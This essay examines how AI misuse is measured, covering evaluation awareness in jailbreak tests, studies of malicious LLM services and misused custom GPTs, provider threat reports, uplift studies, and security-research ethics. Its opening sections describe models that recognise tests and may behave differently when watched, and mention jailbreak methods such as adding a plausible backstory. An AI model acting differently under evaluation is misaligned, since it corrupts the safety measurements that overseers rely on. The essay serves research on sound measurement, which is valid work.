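A website that cloaks reacts to signs that the visitor is a crawler. An AI model can similarly react to signs that a prompt comes from a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, or stated suspicion, that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work by Needham and colleagues showing that leading models can distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use substantially better than chance. The paper also distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so in the written reasoning, and behaving differently because of it.

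*EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures whether a model can recognise a test by showing it a transcript and asking whether it comes from an evaluation or from deployment. It has 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, including public collections of chatbot conversations. A model could score well on such a collection without noticing any signs of testing. Coding sessions by AI agents make up 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the tests, so a rule that labelled every coding session as real and every chat as a test would be right 62% of the time. The benchmark keeps coding sessions and chats separate, so its users can check whether a model's score depends on this difference.

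Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activations of six open-weight models. A simple classifier could partly distinguish tests from real use by reading these activations. In every model, its best version scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a model may not use this information. Heidari and colleagues also found that what a model represents, what it writes and how it responds to interventions can differ. A tester who searches the reasoning for phrases like "this appears to be a test" will therefore miss some cases.

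The evidence that awareness changes behaviour comes mainly from steering, in which researchers alter a model's activations while it runs. Abdelnabi and Salem found that steering the representation of being tested changed how models responded to harmful requests. This shows that awareness can affect compliance, but not how large the effect is in an ordinary test without steering.

#### How this biases a success rate

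Suppose that a model treats a share *r* of test prompts as tests, and wrongly treats a share *f* of real prompts as tests. It complies with a share *a* of the harmful requests it treats as tests and a share *b* of the others. If the requests are otherwise alike, then:

measured rate − rate in real use = (*r* − *f*) × (*a* − *b*)

There is no bias if the model can't tell tests from real use (*r* = *f*), or if it can but behaves the same way (*a* = *b*). As an invented example, suppose the model recognises 60% of tests, mistakes 10% of real prompts for tests, and complies 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% otherwise. The measured compliance rate is then 5.2%, while the rate in real use is 9.2%.

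The bias could also go the other way, because a model might comply more readily if it treats the request as a harmless exercise. A low success rate is therefore not necessarily an underestimate.

Comparing models is the bigger problem. If a newer model recognises 90% of tests and is otherwise identical, its measured rate falls to 2.8%, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. A study over time can't easily detect this, because if every prompt looks like a test, the success rate falls on old, reworded and newly collected jailbreaks alike, just as it would if safeguards had generally improved. An archived model doesn't help as a control, because its ability to recognise tests stays fixed. This ambiguity arose when the UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that newer Claude models attacked less often in a replayed cybersecurity test, but also said more often that they were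 being tested.

Jailbreaks are a partial exception, because real attackers' prompts look artificial too. If an attacker copies a well-known jailbreak from a website, the model receives the same text that a tester would send. A refusal in the test then predicts a refusal in real use, even if the model refused because it suspected a test. Evaluation awareness matters more when the test differs from real attacks, for example by using an obviously fictional company or a famous benchmark question.

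### Why the web researcher's check doesn't work

A researcher can expose a cloaking website by loading the same page again as an ordinary visitor, from a home connection with a normal browser. Since only the visitor has changed, any consistent difference must come from how the site treats visitors. Jailbreak researchers can check the provider in the same way. If a company treated known researchers' accounts differently, sending the same prompts from an ordinary account could reveal it.

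Sending the same prompt from another account can't expose a model that recognises the test from the text, because every clue is still there. To remove the clues, the tester has to rewrite the prompt, which may change the request itself. Suppose a model refuses a bare question about making a weapon but answers when the question comes with a detailed, believable backstory. The model may have stopped treating the prompt as a test, the backstory may have made the request seem legitimate, or both. Adding such a backstory is a common jailbreak technique.

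Comparing the prompts that a model flagged as tests with those it didn't flag has a similar flaw. The most artificial prompts are often the most blatantly harmful, so a model might refuse them more often even if it never considered whether they were tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, examines whether apparent awareness is genuine or only a reaction to format, and includes a harmless control. Testers can also add the same test-like formatting to harmless requests, much as Shen and colleagues put harmless questions into old jailbreaks.

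With open-weight models, researchers can keep the prompt the same and steer the model's activations. This is the closest equivalent to loading the same web page as a different visitor. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models, and it may change more than the model's awareness of being tested.

### Realistic prompts and replayed conversations

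One remedy is to make tests look more like real use by adding typing errors, plausible files and irrelevant details. This should make the model less likely to recognise a test, but testers can't easily confirm that it does. A model that stops mentioning tests in its reasoning may still recognise them. Testers who revise their prompts until the mentions disappear are therefore selecting both for realistic prompts and for prompts that the model recognises as tests without saying so. They would learn more by mixing real conversations with the tests and checking how often the model mistakes one for the other.

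Replaying real conversations makes the user's messages as realistic as possible, because real users wrote them. The tester cuts a conversation off just before one of the chatbot's replies and has a new model write that reply. This works well for only one reply at a time, because the user's next message responded to the old model's reply and may make no sense after a different one. For agents that browse the web or edit files, the tester also has to rebuild the websites and files as they were, and mistakes in the reconstruction can reveal that it is a test.

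Replay also requires real conversations, and the largest collections belong to the providers. Outsiders can use public collections like those in *EvalDetectBench*, but people who share their conversations are unlikely to be typical. A new model may also have been trained on those conversations. Serious harmful requests are presumably rare, too. If one conversation in 10,000 contained one, a random sample of 100,000 would include only about ten, far too few to estimate a success rate. A provider could search its logs for more, but the result would depend on which harmful requests the search found.

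## How much misuse of AI models is there, and who can count it?

Serious misuse is hard to count even for a provider with complete logs, and outsiders don't have the logs. Jailbreak tests don't fill this gap, because they mostly show whether a system can do something harmful at all. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates that question from how well the system does it and whether people actually use it that way.

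The misuse people expect can differ a lot from the misuse that occurs. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s, US government analysts worried that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police. A terrorist group might similarly use a chatbot to plan travel and timing rather than to learn chemistry. Even proof that people misuse a model doesn't show how much harm results, since a phishing email does no damage until somebody falls for it.

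### How many spam messages lead to a sale?

Security researchers faced the same problem with spam. They could see the messages but had no well-documented figure for how often one led to a purchase. An IBM employee had claimed that spam from Storm, a network of hijacked computers, was earning "millions and millions of dollars every day".

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured the rate from inside the Storm network. Storm's machines fetched their instructions through other infected machines that relayed them. The researchers ran eight relays and changed the links in the instructions that passed through. Anyone who clicked one of the changed links reached the researchers' copy of the advertised online pharmacy, which recorded what visitors put in their shopping carts and showed an error when they tried to check out.

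| Stage of the pharmacy campaign, March–April 2008 | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages assigned to the hijacked machines | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site by people | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

That is one attempted purchase per 12 million messages. The best-known previous figure, from a newspaper investigation of a single spammer, was more than 4,000 times higher, although it was for a different product five years earlier. The researchers also had to separate people from programs, because automated visitors made 87% of the non-image requests to the pharmacy site.

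The 28 carts were worth $2,731.88. Kanich and colleagues estimated that their relays handled about 1.5% of the network, which implies revenue of about $7,000 a day for the whole campaign, or $3.5 million a year if it never paused. That is far less than millions a day, but the estimate is based on only 28 buyers. Given chance variation, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 40 purchases, or roughly $2.3 million to $5.1 million a year, before allowing for any error in the 1.5%.

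At the reported retail price of just under $80 per million messages, sending the spam would have cost over $25,000, about ten times what the carts were worth. The researchers therefore suspected that Storm's operators were running the pharmacy campaign themselves instead of selling the service to someone else. They warned strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns.

An equivalent study of AI misuse would trace a model's harmful replies to the messages criminals send, the people who respond and the money those people lose. None of the AI studies discussed below covers all of these steps.

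### When a few answers decide the total

Researchers can also estimate hidden crime by asking victims. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why this worked so badly for cybercrime losses. If a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million, each dollar of claimed losses adds $200,000 to the national estimate, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion.

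Mistakes and lies in surveys of losses don't cancel out, because respondents can't report a loss below zero but can exaggerate without limit. In a 2006 survey of identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two implausible answers out of about 5,000. Including them would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the total. The commission published estimates of $47 billion for 2004, $15.6 billion for 2006 and $54 billion for 2008, and the differences are probably due more to the surveys than to changes in identity theft.

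These errors are worse when victims are rare. Florêncio and Herley calculate that one survey of 4,000 people contained about three phishing victims. If victims are five times as likely as other people to respond, a survey will find about five times too many of them. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% falsely claim to be, half of the reported victims are not real, however many people the survey reaches.

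Florêncio and Herley recommend ignoring any loss estimate that gives a mean without the median or some other measure of concentration. In one phishing survey the median loss was $200 and the mean was $857, which suggests that a few large claims dominated the total. A survey that asked companies what AI-assisted attacks had cost them would have the same problems and a new one, because victims often can't tell whether the attacker used AI.

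### Criminal services built on AI models

Researchers can also study what criminals advertise. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) collected 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Using 145 search terms related to language models, the researchers found 25 listings for 14 malicious AI services, including WormGPT and FraudGPT. Most of the services cost around $60 to $200 a month.

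An advertised service may not exist. Lin and colleagues bought seven of the services and got two more as free samples. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, and other WormGPT buyers complained of the same problem. They estimate that WormGPT took in over $28,000 in three months, and cite this as a sign that such services are lucrative. At the advertised price of €100 a month, that is roughly 250 monthly payments. Some of the money evidently came from buyers whom the seller cheated, so the revenue figure is a poor measure of attacks, or even of use.

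Most of the services that did exist added little to other companies' models. Some used jailbreak prompts with commercial models, and others used "uncensored" models, which have no safeguards. On Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites for hosting chatbots, the team also found 198 free projects that would produce malware, phishing emails or phishing pages. The ones on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses, compared with 3,846 for a random sample of 100 other projects. Lin and colleagues call this alarming, but they give no medians, so a few very popular projects could account for the gap. The figure also counts every use, harmful or not.

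Their tests of quality were easy to pass. Malware passed if it compiled, and counted as evasive if none of the antivirus tools on the file-scanning service VirusTotal flagged it. A program that compiled and did nothing would pass both tests. The team also tried some of the code against deliberately vulnerable targets. According to *AI’s Criminal Underground Revealed*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, none of the 22 programs that compiled for one target altered its database or exposed its data. For a second target, seven of 39 launched successful attacks, but not the ones the researchers had asked for. Today's models write much better code, so these results are weak evidence of what such services could do now.

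*Malla* covers sellers whose advertisements on nine markets match its search terms. It misses private channels and, probably more importantly, criminals who ask an ordinary chatbot for help.

### Misused custom GPTs

OpenAI lets anyone configure a version of ChatGPT, called a GPT, and publish it in the company's GPT Store. In *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how many GPTs break OpenAI's rules. The store has no full public index, so every two weeks their program searched it for each of the 10,000 most common English words. By October 2024 the program had found 755,297 GPTs.

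A language model then scored each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions for signs of a forbidden purpose, and flagged 3,166 GPTs. Two of the researchers checked each one and agreed that 2,051, or 0.27% of the collection, were misused.

That percentage probably underestimates the share of rule-breaking GPTs. On a labelled test set, the scoring caught 83% of misused GPTs, but the set included only GPTs that had scored at least 0.5 out of 1, with about equal numbers from most score ranges. The test therefore can't show how many misused GPTs the scoring missed among the far larger number with low scores. The scoring would also miss a harmful GPT whose builder gave it an innocent description. In a separate check of links, the team found 446 GPTs that displayed malicious web domains, some of them posing as legitimate trading platforms.

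The 0.27% also doesn't measure how often people use these GPTs. The 2,051 GPTs had an average of 361 interactions each, but one that rewrites AI-generated text to get it past AI detectors had about 300,000, or about 40% of the total. Without it, the average falls to about 215. The number of GPTs also overstates the number of people involved, since one builder took four hours to make 97 GPTs for evading AI detectors. The misuse categories are broad enough to include sports betting tips, because OpenAI's policies restrict gambling.

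GPTracker records what builders advertise and, through test chats, how their GPTs reply. Its method gives no access to real users' prompts, private GPTs or use of ordinary ChatGPT.

### Two million public conversations

Some real conversations are public, usually because users agreed to share them or took part in a contest. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six public collections, with 2,224,629 conversations in total. It classed 36,288 (1.6%) as successful jailbreaks and 73,941 (3.3%) as unsuccessful attempts.

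These rates measure toxic text, not misuse or even jailbreaking as most researchers use the word. Creo and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity score on both sides of the conversation. They recorded a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's text were toxic, and an unsuccessful one if only the user's was. They chose this definition because intent is hard to measure. It misses a polite request for a convincing fake letter from a bank, and it may count an obscene joke between a user and a chatbot as a jailbreak.

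The definition also weakens their main finding, that jailbreaks are no more complex than normal conversations. They compared the two on measures such as vocabulary and how well the text compresses, and found mostly negligible differences. They conclude that attackers have reached a practical ceiling, contrary to the usual story of an arms race. But a sophisticated jailbreak often works by making a harmful request look harmless, so the toxicity score would tend to count it as a normal conversation. The jailbreak group would then contain mainly crude attempts.

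Creo and colleagues' result over time is more useful. In WildChat, the only large collection with dates over a long period, users' messages stayed about as toxic as before, while the model's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. They attribute the drop to updates to the models behind the chatbot, which is plausible because users' messages changed so little.

The collections cover participants in two hacking contests at the DEF CON security conference and people willing to have their conversations published. Someone planning a real crime has good reason to avoid both.

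### Scans for exposed model servers

People can also run open-weight models on their own machines, where no provider keeps logs. Ollama, a popular free program for this, doesn't require a password, so anyone can use the model if the machine's owner leaves Ollama reachable from the internet. Researchers can find these exposed machines with the same kind of scan used to count the websites vulnerable to Heartbleed.

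In September 2025, Cisco's Talos security group reported just over 1,100 exposed Ollama servers. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000. Most of this difference may come from how the servers were counted rather than from growth. Talos ran a quick search of Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices, while SentinelOne and Censys counted every address they saw over 293 days. Many home connections change address, so the larger total can include the same machine more than once. The number of servers online on a typical day would be easier to interpret.

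These scans come closest to a census, but they count only carelessly exposed servers. They can show which models a server offers, but not what anyone asks them. They would miss a criminal's properly configured private server.

### What only providers can see

A company that runs a commercial model can read the prompts and replies, link conversations to accounts and payments, and notice when several accounts behave alike. Linking conversations matters because an attacker can spread a harmful project over many of them. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues point out in *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* that the purpose of some attacks is visible only across a whole session, or several. An outsider with a random sample of single conversations would miss these attacks.

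Anthropic and OpenAI publish threat reports on some of the misuse they find. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November, it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a small number of them. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024.

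Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking what a model was used for in observed misuse, who used it, and how often. Threat reports help answer the first two questions. They can document real operations in more detail than any outside study of markets or public chats could, and one confirmed case is enough to show that a type of misuse happens.

They are nearly useless for the third. The companies choose which cases to publish, and they can only choose from those they detected, which are probably skewed towards clumsy or large operations. They don't say how many accounts or conversations they searched. If OpenAI's next total rose to 80 networks, the increase could come from more misuse, more investigators or better detection. A "network" may also be one person with five accounts or an organisation with hundreds.

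Definitions can change as well. Shen and colleagues dropped legal, financial and health advice from their categories because updates had made OpenAI's rules on them unclear. A provider's count of violations could rise or fall with its policy, even if nobody behaved differently. The companies also aren't neutral. Florêncio and Herley quote a complaint that security statistics often come from bodies with an interest in reporting too much or too little. An AI company may have reasons to do either, since a high count could make it look vigilant and a low count could make its product look safe.

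#### Studying usage without reading it

Privacy is one reason companies publish so little. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system meant to let it study usage without having staff read conversations. A model first summarises each conversation. Clio groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio then discards groups that are too small, checks the descriptions for anything that could identify a person, and arranges the remaining groups in a hierarchy for analysts to browse. Anthropic applied it to a million conversations.

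Clio can find patterns that nobody thought to search for. In one case, it found a group of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation clearly broke the rules. It also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's other detectors, which had flagged job seekers' CVs because they contained personal information and had missed some harmful requests presented as translation.

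Clio is less suited to measuring the rarest and most serious misuse. Its minimum group size protects individuals, but it also hides a single person with an unusual plan. The shares Clio reports also depend on how well a model summarises and sorts the conversations, so a small category could be mostly errors.

### Why rare misuse is hard to count

Suppose a provider screens a million conversations, of which 0.1% (1,000) involve misuse. Its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That makes 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. The same arithmetic applies to imaginary victims in the surveys Florêncio and Herley discuss.

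The table shows what the same detector would report if misuse were more or less common.

| True share of misuse | True alarms | False alarms | Total flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |

When misuse falls tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, the number of flags falls by only 7%. A provider that reported only flags could miss a large fall or rise in misuse.

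The correction for a judge's errors works in principle, but it needs an extremely precise estimate of the judge's false positive rate. If the provider believes the rate is 1% and it is really 1.1%, the corrected estimate of misuse will be 0.21% instead of 0.1%.

A better method is to have people read a random sample of the flags. In the 0.1% case, about 83 of 1,000 sampled flags would be real. If the readers made no mistakes, the provider could then estimate that its detector had found about 900 cases, give or take 190. Finding the misuse that the detector missed is much harder. The 100 missed cases are spread over 989,110 unflagged conversations, so someone would have to read nearly 10,000 of them to expect to find one.

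A provider can estimate the misuse its detector misses with less work in two ways. It can sample more heavily from conversations that scored just below the detector's threshold, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It can also insert known examples of misuse and see how many the detector catches. The inserted examples have to resemble real misuse, though, and misuse that nobody has noticed may look different.

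### Did the model make harm easier?

Even a perfect count of misuse wouldn't show how much the models helped attackers. OpenAI concluded in its October 2025 report that attackers were mostly using its models to speed up familiar methods. That may be right, but a company that only observes attackers who use AI can't know how well they would have done without it.

Uplift studies try to measure this difference. In a 2023 exercise that Goldstein and Sastry describe, students at MIT got chatbots to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic, along with instructions for making them. The result drew policymakers' attention, but the exercise didn't compare the chatbots with Google, so it couldn't show whether the chatbots had helped. Later studies that included a comparison had less clear results.

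Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three experimental conditions. Some participants do a task with ordinary tools such as web search, others do it with the AI model as well, and the model does it alone. The third condition shows whether people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer. Asking volunteers to build a weapon would be unethical, so the task has to be a safe substitute, and researchers need evidence that success on it predicts success on the dangerous one.

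Vaccaro and colleagues' main measure is the uplift ratio, which is performance with AI divided by performance without it. If 10% of participants succeed with AI and 2% succeed with ordinary tools, the ratio is 5. They suggest 5 as an example of an effect that matters for safety, and want studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. They criticise existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing control groups and methods that don't allow comparison.

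Increases with the same ratio can differ greatly in size and in how much evidence a study needs to detect them. To detect a rise from 2% to 10% with 95% probability, a trial needs about 220 people per group. It needs only about 28 per group to detect a rise from 10% to 50%, which adds 40 successes per hundred people instead of eight.

If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. But if the true success rate without AI is 5%, a control group of 20 would have no successes 36% of the time. A single success in the AI group would then produce an infinite ratio, even if the model had no effect. Researchers should therefore report both success rates with their margins of error, as well as the ratio.

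For jailbreak research, it would be useful to add a fourth group that gets the same model with its safeguards removed. If this group does no better than the group with the ordinary model, either the safeguards prevent little harm or the model is of little help even without them. The comparison with web search would help to distinguish these two explanations.

### Figures that would make provider counts comparable

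Providers can publish rates when they choose to. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and warned that such rare events are hard to measure. That isn't misuse, but the estimate has a defined population and a period, which a count of disrupted networks lacks. For misuse, readers would need:

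- the number of conversations and active accounts that the company screened, for each product, and any customers it left out
- the definition of each kind of misuse, and whether the count is of messages, conversations, accounts or groups of people
- results under both the old and the new definition for at least one month whenever a definition changes
- the share of flags that people confirmed in a random sample, and an estimate of how much the detector missed
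- the median number of violations per offending account, and the share that came from the ten most active accounts
- how the company learned of each published case, such as its own monitoring, a tip or a police request
- what is known about victims and losses, separately from what the model wrote

None of this requires publishing anyone's conversations, though a company might reasonably withhold details that would help attackers test its detectors. Two companies' figures would still describe different sets of customers. If one company bans a criminal who then moves to a rival or downloads an open-weight model, its count will fall while the amount of crime stays the same.

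## Who can a study harm, and what permission does it need?

Neither the shoppers in Kanich and colleagues' spam study nor the owners of the hijacked computers had agreed to take part. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's first ethics papers, in 2009, to arguments over whether researchers should infiltrate such botnets. By 2012, the field had a set of written principles.

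### The Menlo Report

In *The Menlo Report* (2012), Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues adapted the Belmont Report of 1979, the basis of US rules for medical and behavioural research, to studies of computers and networks. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the work, but Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013) stress in a companion document that it is guidance and not official policy. It has four principles:

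- Respect for persons: people take part voluntarily and know what they are agreeing to. Researchers also owe respect to people who aren't the target of a study but feel its effects.
- Beneficence: researchers avoid harm where they can, and weigh the remaining risks against the benefits to society. Benefits to the researchers themselves don't count.
- Justice: researchers share out burdens and benefits fairly, and don't pick a group just because it is convenient to study.
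- Respect for law and public interest: researchers check which laws apply, are open about their methods and results, and answer for the consequences.

The first three principles come from the Belmont Report. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues added the fourth because an online study can fall under many countries' laws, which may conflict.

Ordinary ethics review often misses security studies. In the US, an institutional review board (IRB) has to approve federally funded research on "human subjects". A human subject is a living person whom the researcher intervenes or interacts with to get data, or whose identifiable private information the researcher gets. Someone who probes routers or submits code to a software project can honestly tell the board that they are studying a machine. *The Menlo Report* therefore replaces the question of whether a study has human subjects with whether it could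 harm humans. Many boards also lack the technical knowledge to see a risk, and may wrongly exempt a study from full review.

Asking everyone for consent is often impossible, for example when a study involves hundreds of thousands of hijacked home computers. US rules let a board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare, the study couldn't practicably go ahead without it, and the researchers inform people afterwards where appropriate. A waiver doesn't remove legal risk, because privacy and trespass laws may still require the system owner's consent.

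### Three studies that shaped the norms

#### The Carna census

In 2012, an anonymous researcher found that hundreds of thousands of devices, mostly home routers and television set-top boxes, accepted remote logins with a default password or no password. The researcher installed a scanning program on about 420,000 of them and used them to map the whole IPv4 internet. The results came out in March 2013 with nine terabytes of raw logs, according to *Carna Botnet Scans* by CAIDA, an internet data research centre.

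The researcher's own report, *Internet Census 2012*, describes many precautions. The program ran at the lowest priority and disappeared when the device restarted. It left a note with a contact address. The researcher didn't look at traffic passing through the devices and avoided rare types of equipment, including industrial controls and door security systems. But when the researcher found a malicious program taking over the same devices, the researcher closed the devices' remote logins to keep it out. This may well have protected the owners, but a stranger was still making a decision about their property. The researcher also logged in to even simpler devices to trace network routes, partly because it was "a fun idea".

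In its response, *Internet Census 2012* (2013), the security company Rapid7 judged the method unethical despite the good intentions, and illegal in most countries. The benefits were also smaller than they looked. The anonymous researcher had calculated that 100,000 devices could scan the address space within an hour. ZMap, published later in 2013, could scan it faster from a single machine, without breaking into any devices.

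#### Encore

*Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) set out to measure web censorship from the places where people experience it, using a short script that website owners could add to their pages. When someone opened such a page, the script made their browser try to load something from a site that might be blocked, then reported whether it had loaded. The visitor saw nothing and didn't have to install anything. By January 2015, the measurements had run for seven months on sites belonging to at least 17 volunteers, according to *No Encore for Encore?* (Narayanan and Zevenbergen, 2015).

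The website owners volunteered, but their visitors bore the risk. Network records in a repressive country would show that a visitor had tried to reach a banned site. After discussing this with other researchers, the team limited its targets to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, explains that ordinary web pages often make browsers contact these sites anyway, so the extra requests would hardly stand out.

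Burnett and Feamster had consulted their review boards, which raised no objection. The SIGCOMM 2015 programme committee accepted the paper but printed a statement above the abstract, saying that it endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments and that future guidelines should forbid exposing users to an "appreciable risk of substantial harm" without informed consent. The committee said it would have rejected the paper without review if the team hadn't consulted the boards, though it evidently thought the boards had missed something.

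#### Hypocrite commits

To test whether someone could slip security flaws into open-source software, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, without telling the maintainers who review such changes. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted their paper in 2021. The maintainers objected to having been experimented on and banned contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew the paper.

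*Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) points out that the team hadn't realised it was enrolling people in an experiment. The team went to its review board only after peer reviewers suggested it, and the board decided that this wasn't human-subjects research, even though the experiment depended on how particular people would react to a deception. Both here and in Encore, a board reviewed the study but missed the problem that later caused the controversy.

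### Scanning etiquette

An internet scan reaches millions of strangers' machines, and researchers can't ask every owner for permission. They have developed customs instead, which Learmonth (2026) sets out in *Considerations for Performing Safe Measurement on the Internet*, a draft for an internet research group.

Researchers who scan networks should identify themselves, so that an operator who notices a probe can find out what it is for and whom to contact. The scanning tool ZMap, for example, puts the number 54321 in the same field of every packet. Researchers should also limit how much traffic they send, because it may cost the recipient money and can look like an attack. One researcher whom Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed changed a study because even a standard scan might crash some old equipment. Finally, researchers should keep a "Do Not Scan" list and add any network whose operator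 asks to be left alone.

Learmonth distinguishes three kinds of consent. Informed consent comes from the users. Proxy consent comes from someone who knows what the users expect, such as an employer or network operator. Implied consent is a presumption about what people would accept. For instance, a researcher can presume that the operator of a popular web server would accept surveys of which encryption it supports, but not a flood of connections. Implied consent isn't enough for a study that may collect sensitive or identifying data. By this standard, Encore would have needed its visitors' informed consent.

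Some of these customs can make a study less accurate. Excluding networks that refuse to be scanned probably has little effect, since few refuse. Labelling probes can have a much larger effect, because a censor could let the labelled probes through and block everyone else. Learmonth therefore allows researchers to omit the label if it would defeat the purpose of the study. Similarly, an AI provider that knows which accounts belong to jailbreak testers could treat them differently from other users.

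### What conferences now require

The four leading security conferences began to mention ethics in their calls for papers between 2013 and 2017. After the Linux case, several set up research ethics committees. When reviewers flag a paper, one or two committee members question the authors, and the committee advises the programme chairs, who decide.

USENIX Security, one of the four, went further in 2025 and required every paper to discuss ethics. For 2026, USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* requires a separate appendix called "Ethical Considerations", and the chairs may reject a paper unread if the appendix is missing, inadequate or wrongly titled. By default, authors have to identify everyone the study might affect, including companies and the research team, and describe the possible harms and what they did to reduce them. They also have to justify doing the research and publishing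 it. Violating someone's rights counts as a harm even if it causes no damage. A review board's approval is not a sufficient defence, nor is the fact that earlier studies did the same thing.

These rules explicitly cover tests of services that give access to non-public models. Researchers must consider how much of the provider's computing and staff time the test would use, whether it could corrupt the system, and whether it could affect other customers. They should also look for less intrusive methods and scale the experiment down where they can.

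#### Do the rules work?

Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers that the four conferences published in 2024, before the mandatory sections, and found no discussion of ethics in 839 of them (73%). That figure overstates the neglect, because most of the 839 were proofs, system designs or similar work with nobody obvious to harm. Of the 116 papers involving human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, compared with only 213 of the other 1,038, or about one in five. Across all the papers, 257 mentioned reporting security flaws to those responsible, but only 159 weighed risks against benefits.

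Published papers understate how much researchers think about ethics, because they leave out studies that researchers decided not to do. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 researchers, and several said they had dropped ideas they couldn't find an acceptable way to carry out. But the interviewees mostly relied on instinct, experience and colleagues, and many had received no formal training.

Hantke and colleagues examined 99 calls for papers and interviewed 20 researchers, half of them senior, about the newer rules. In the first round under the mandatory policy, USENIX Security rejected over 20% of submissions, mainly because they had no ethics section. According to the programme chairs, 350 of the year's 2,385 submissions failed for breaking submission rules of any kind. The number fell from 245 in the first round to 105 in the second, evidently because authors learned to include the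 ethics section.

It is less clear that they learned anything else. More than half of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees said that writing the section helped them reflect, but people who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most. Two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section, and a programme chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". One interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one of the four conferences and accepted at another.

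Neither study measured whether the rules reduced harm. The rules probably prevent little harm directly, because a committee sees a paper after the experiment is over, but a rejection may deter later teams from similar experiments. Some junior researchers wanted advice earlier, but two senior researchers recalled that a service offering it had closed, partly for lack of interest.

The committees also see only the papers that reviewers flag, and a reviewer focused on the technical content may miss a problem. One interviewee suggested sending the committees a random sample of papers, which would show how many problems reviewers miss, much as inspecting a sample of unflagged machines shows what a scanner misses.

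### Who could be harmed by three kinds of AI study?

*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a study or be affected by it. Direct stakeholders take part in the research or run the systems it examines. Indirect stakeholders are affected later, for instance because they use software in which the study found a flaw. The table applies this distinction to three common study designs.

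| | Querying a hosted model | Collecting prompts from forums | Running an agent with internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct stakeholders | The provider's staff, the testers | People who post, moderators, researchers who read the posts | Owners of any system the agent contacts, the test team |
| Indirect stakeholders | Other customers, victims of a jailbreak that others copy | Other forum members, victims of a jailbreak that others copy | Users of any software or service the agent changes |
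| Main risks | Staff time, distorted misuse figures, a ban for the testers | Loss of privacy, exposure of people who expected a small audience | Intrusion, deception, damage to strangers' systems |
| Who can agree beforehand | The provider | Forum owners, for some purposes | Owners of systems on a fixed list |
| Most useful precaution | Limit requests and identify the tests afterwards | Store as little about people as possible | Block everything outside the list |

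#### Querying a hosted model

Jailbreak tests can be large. Shen and colleagues' test used 107,250 requests for each version of GPT-3.5. Testers usually pay for the computing, but not for the time the provider's employees spend investigating the resulting alerts.

The tests also end up in the provider's logs. If a million ordinary conversations include 100 cases of misuse, a study of that size would add about a thousand tests for every real case. A provider that couldn't tell the tests from real misuse might publish badly inflated figures or spend its effort on the wrong accounts.

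Announcing the tests in advance would let the provider exclude them from its figures, but it would also let the provider treat them differently. As a compromise, testers can give the provider the account names and dates after collecting the data, so that it can remove the tests then. This resembles the debriefing that review boards often require when a study has deceived its participants. Testers can also reduce the load on the provider by trying out the method on an open-weight model and running only the final version on the hosted one.

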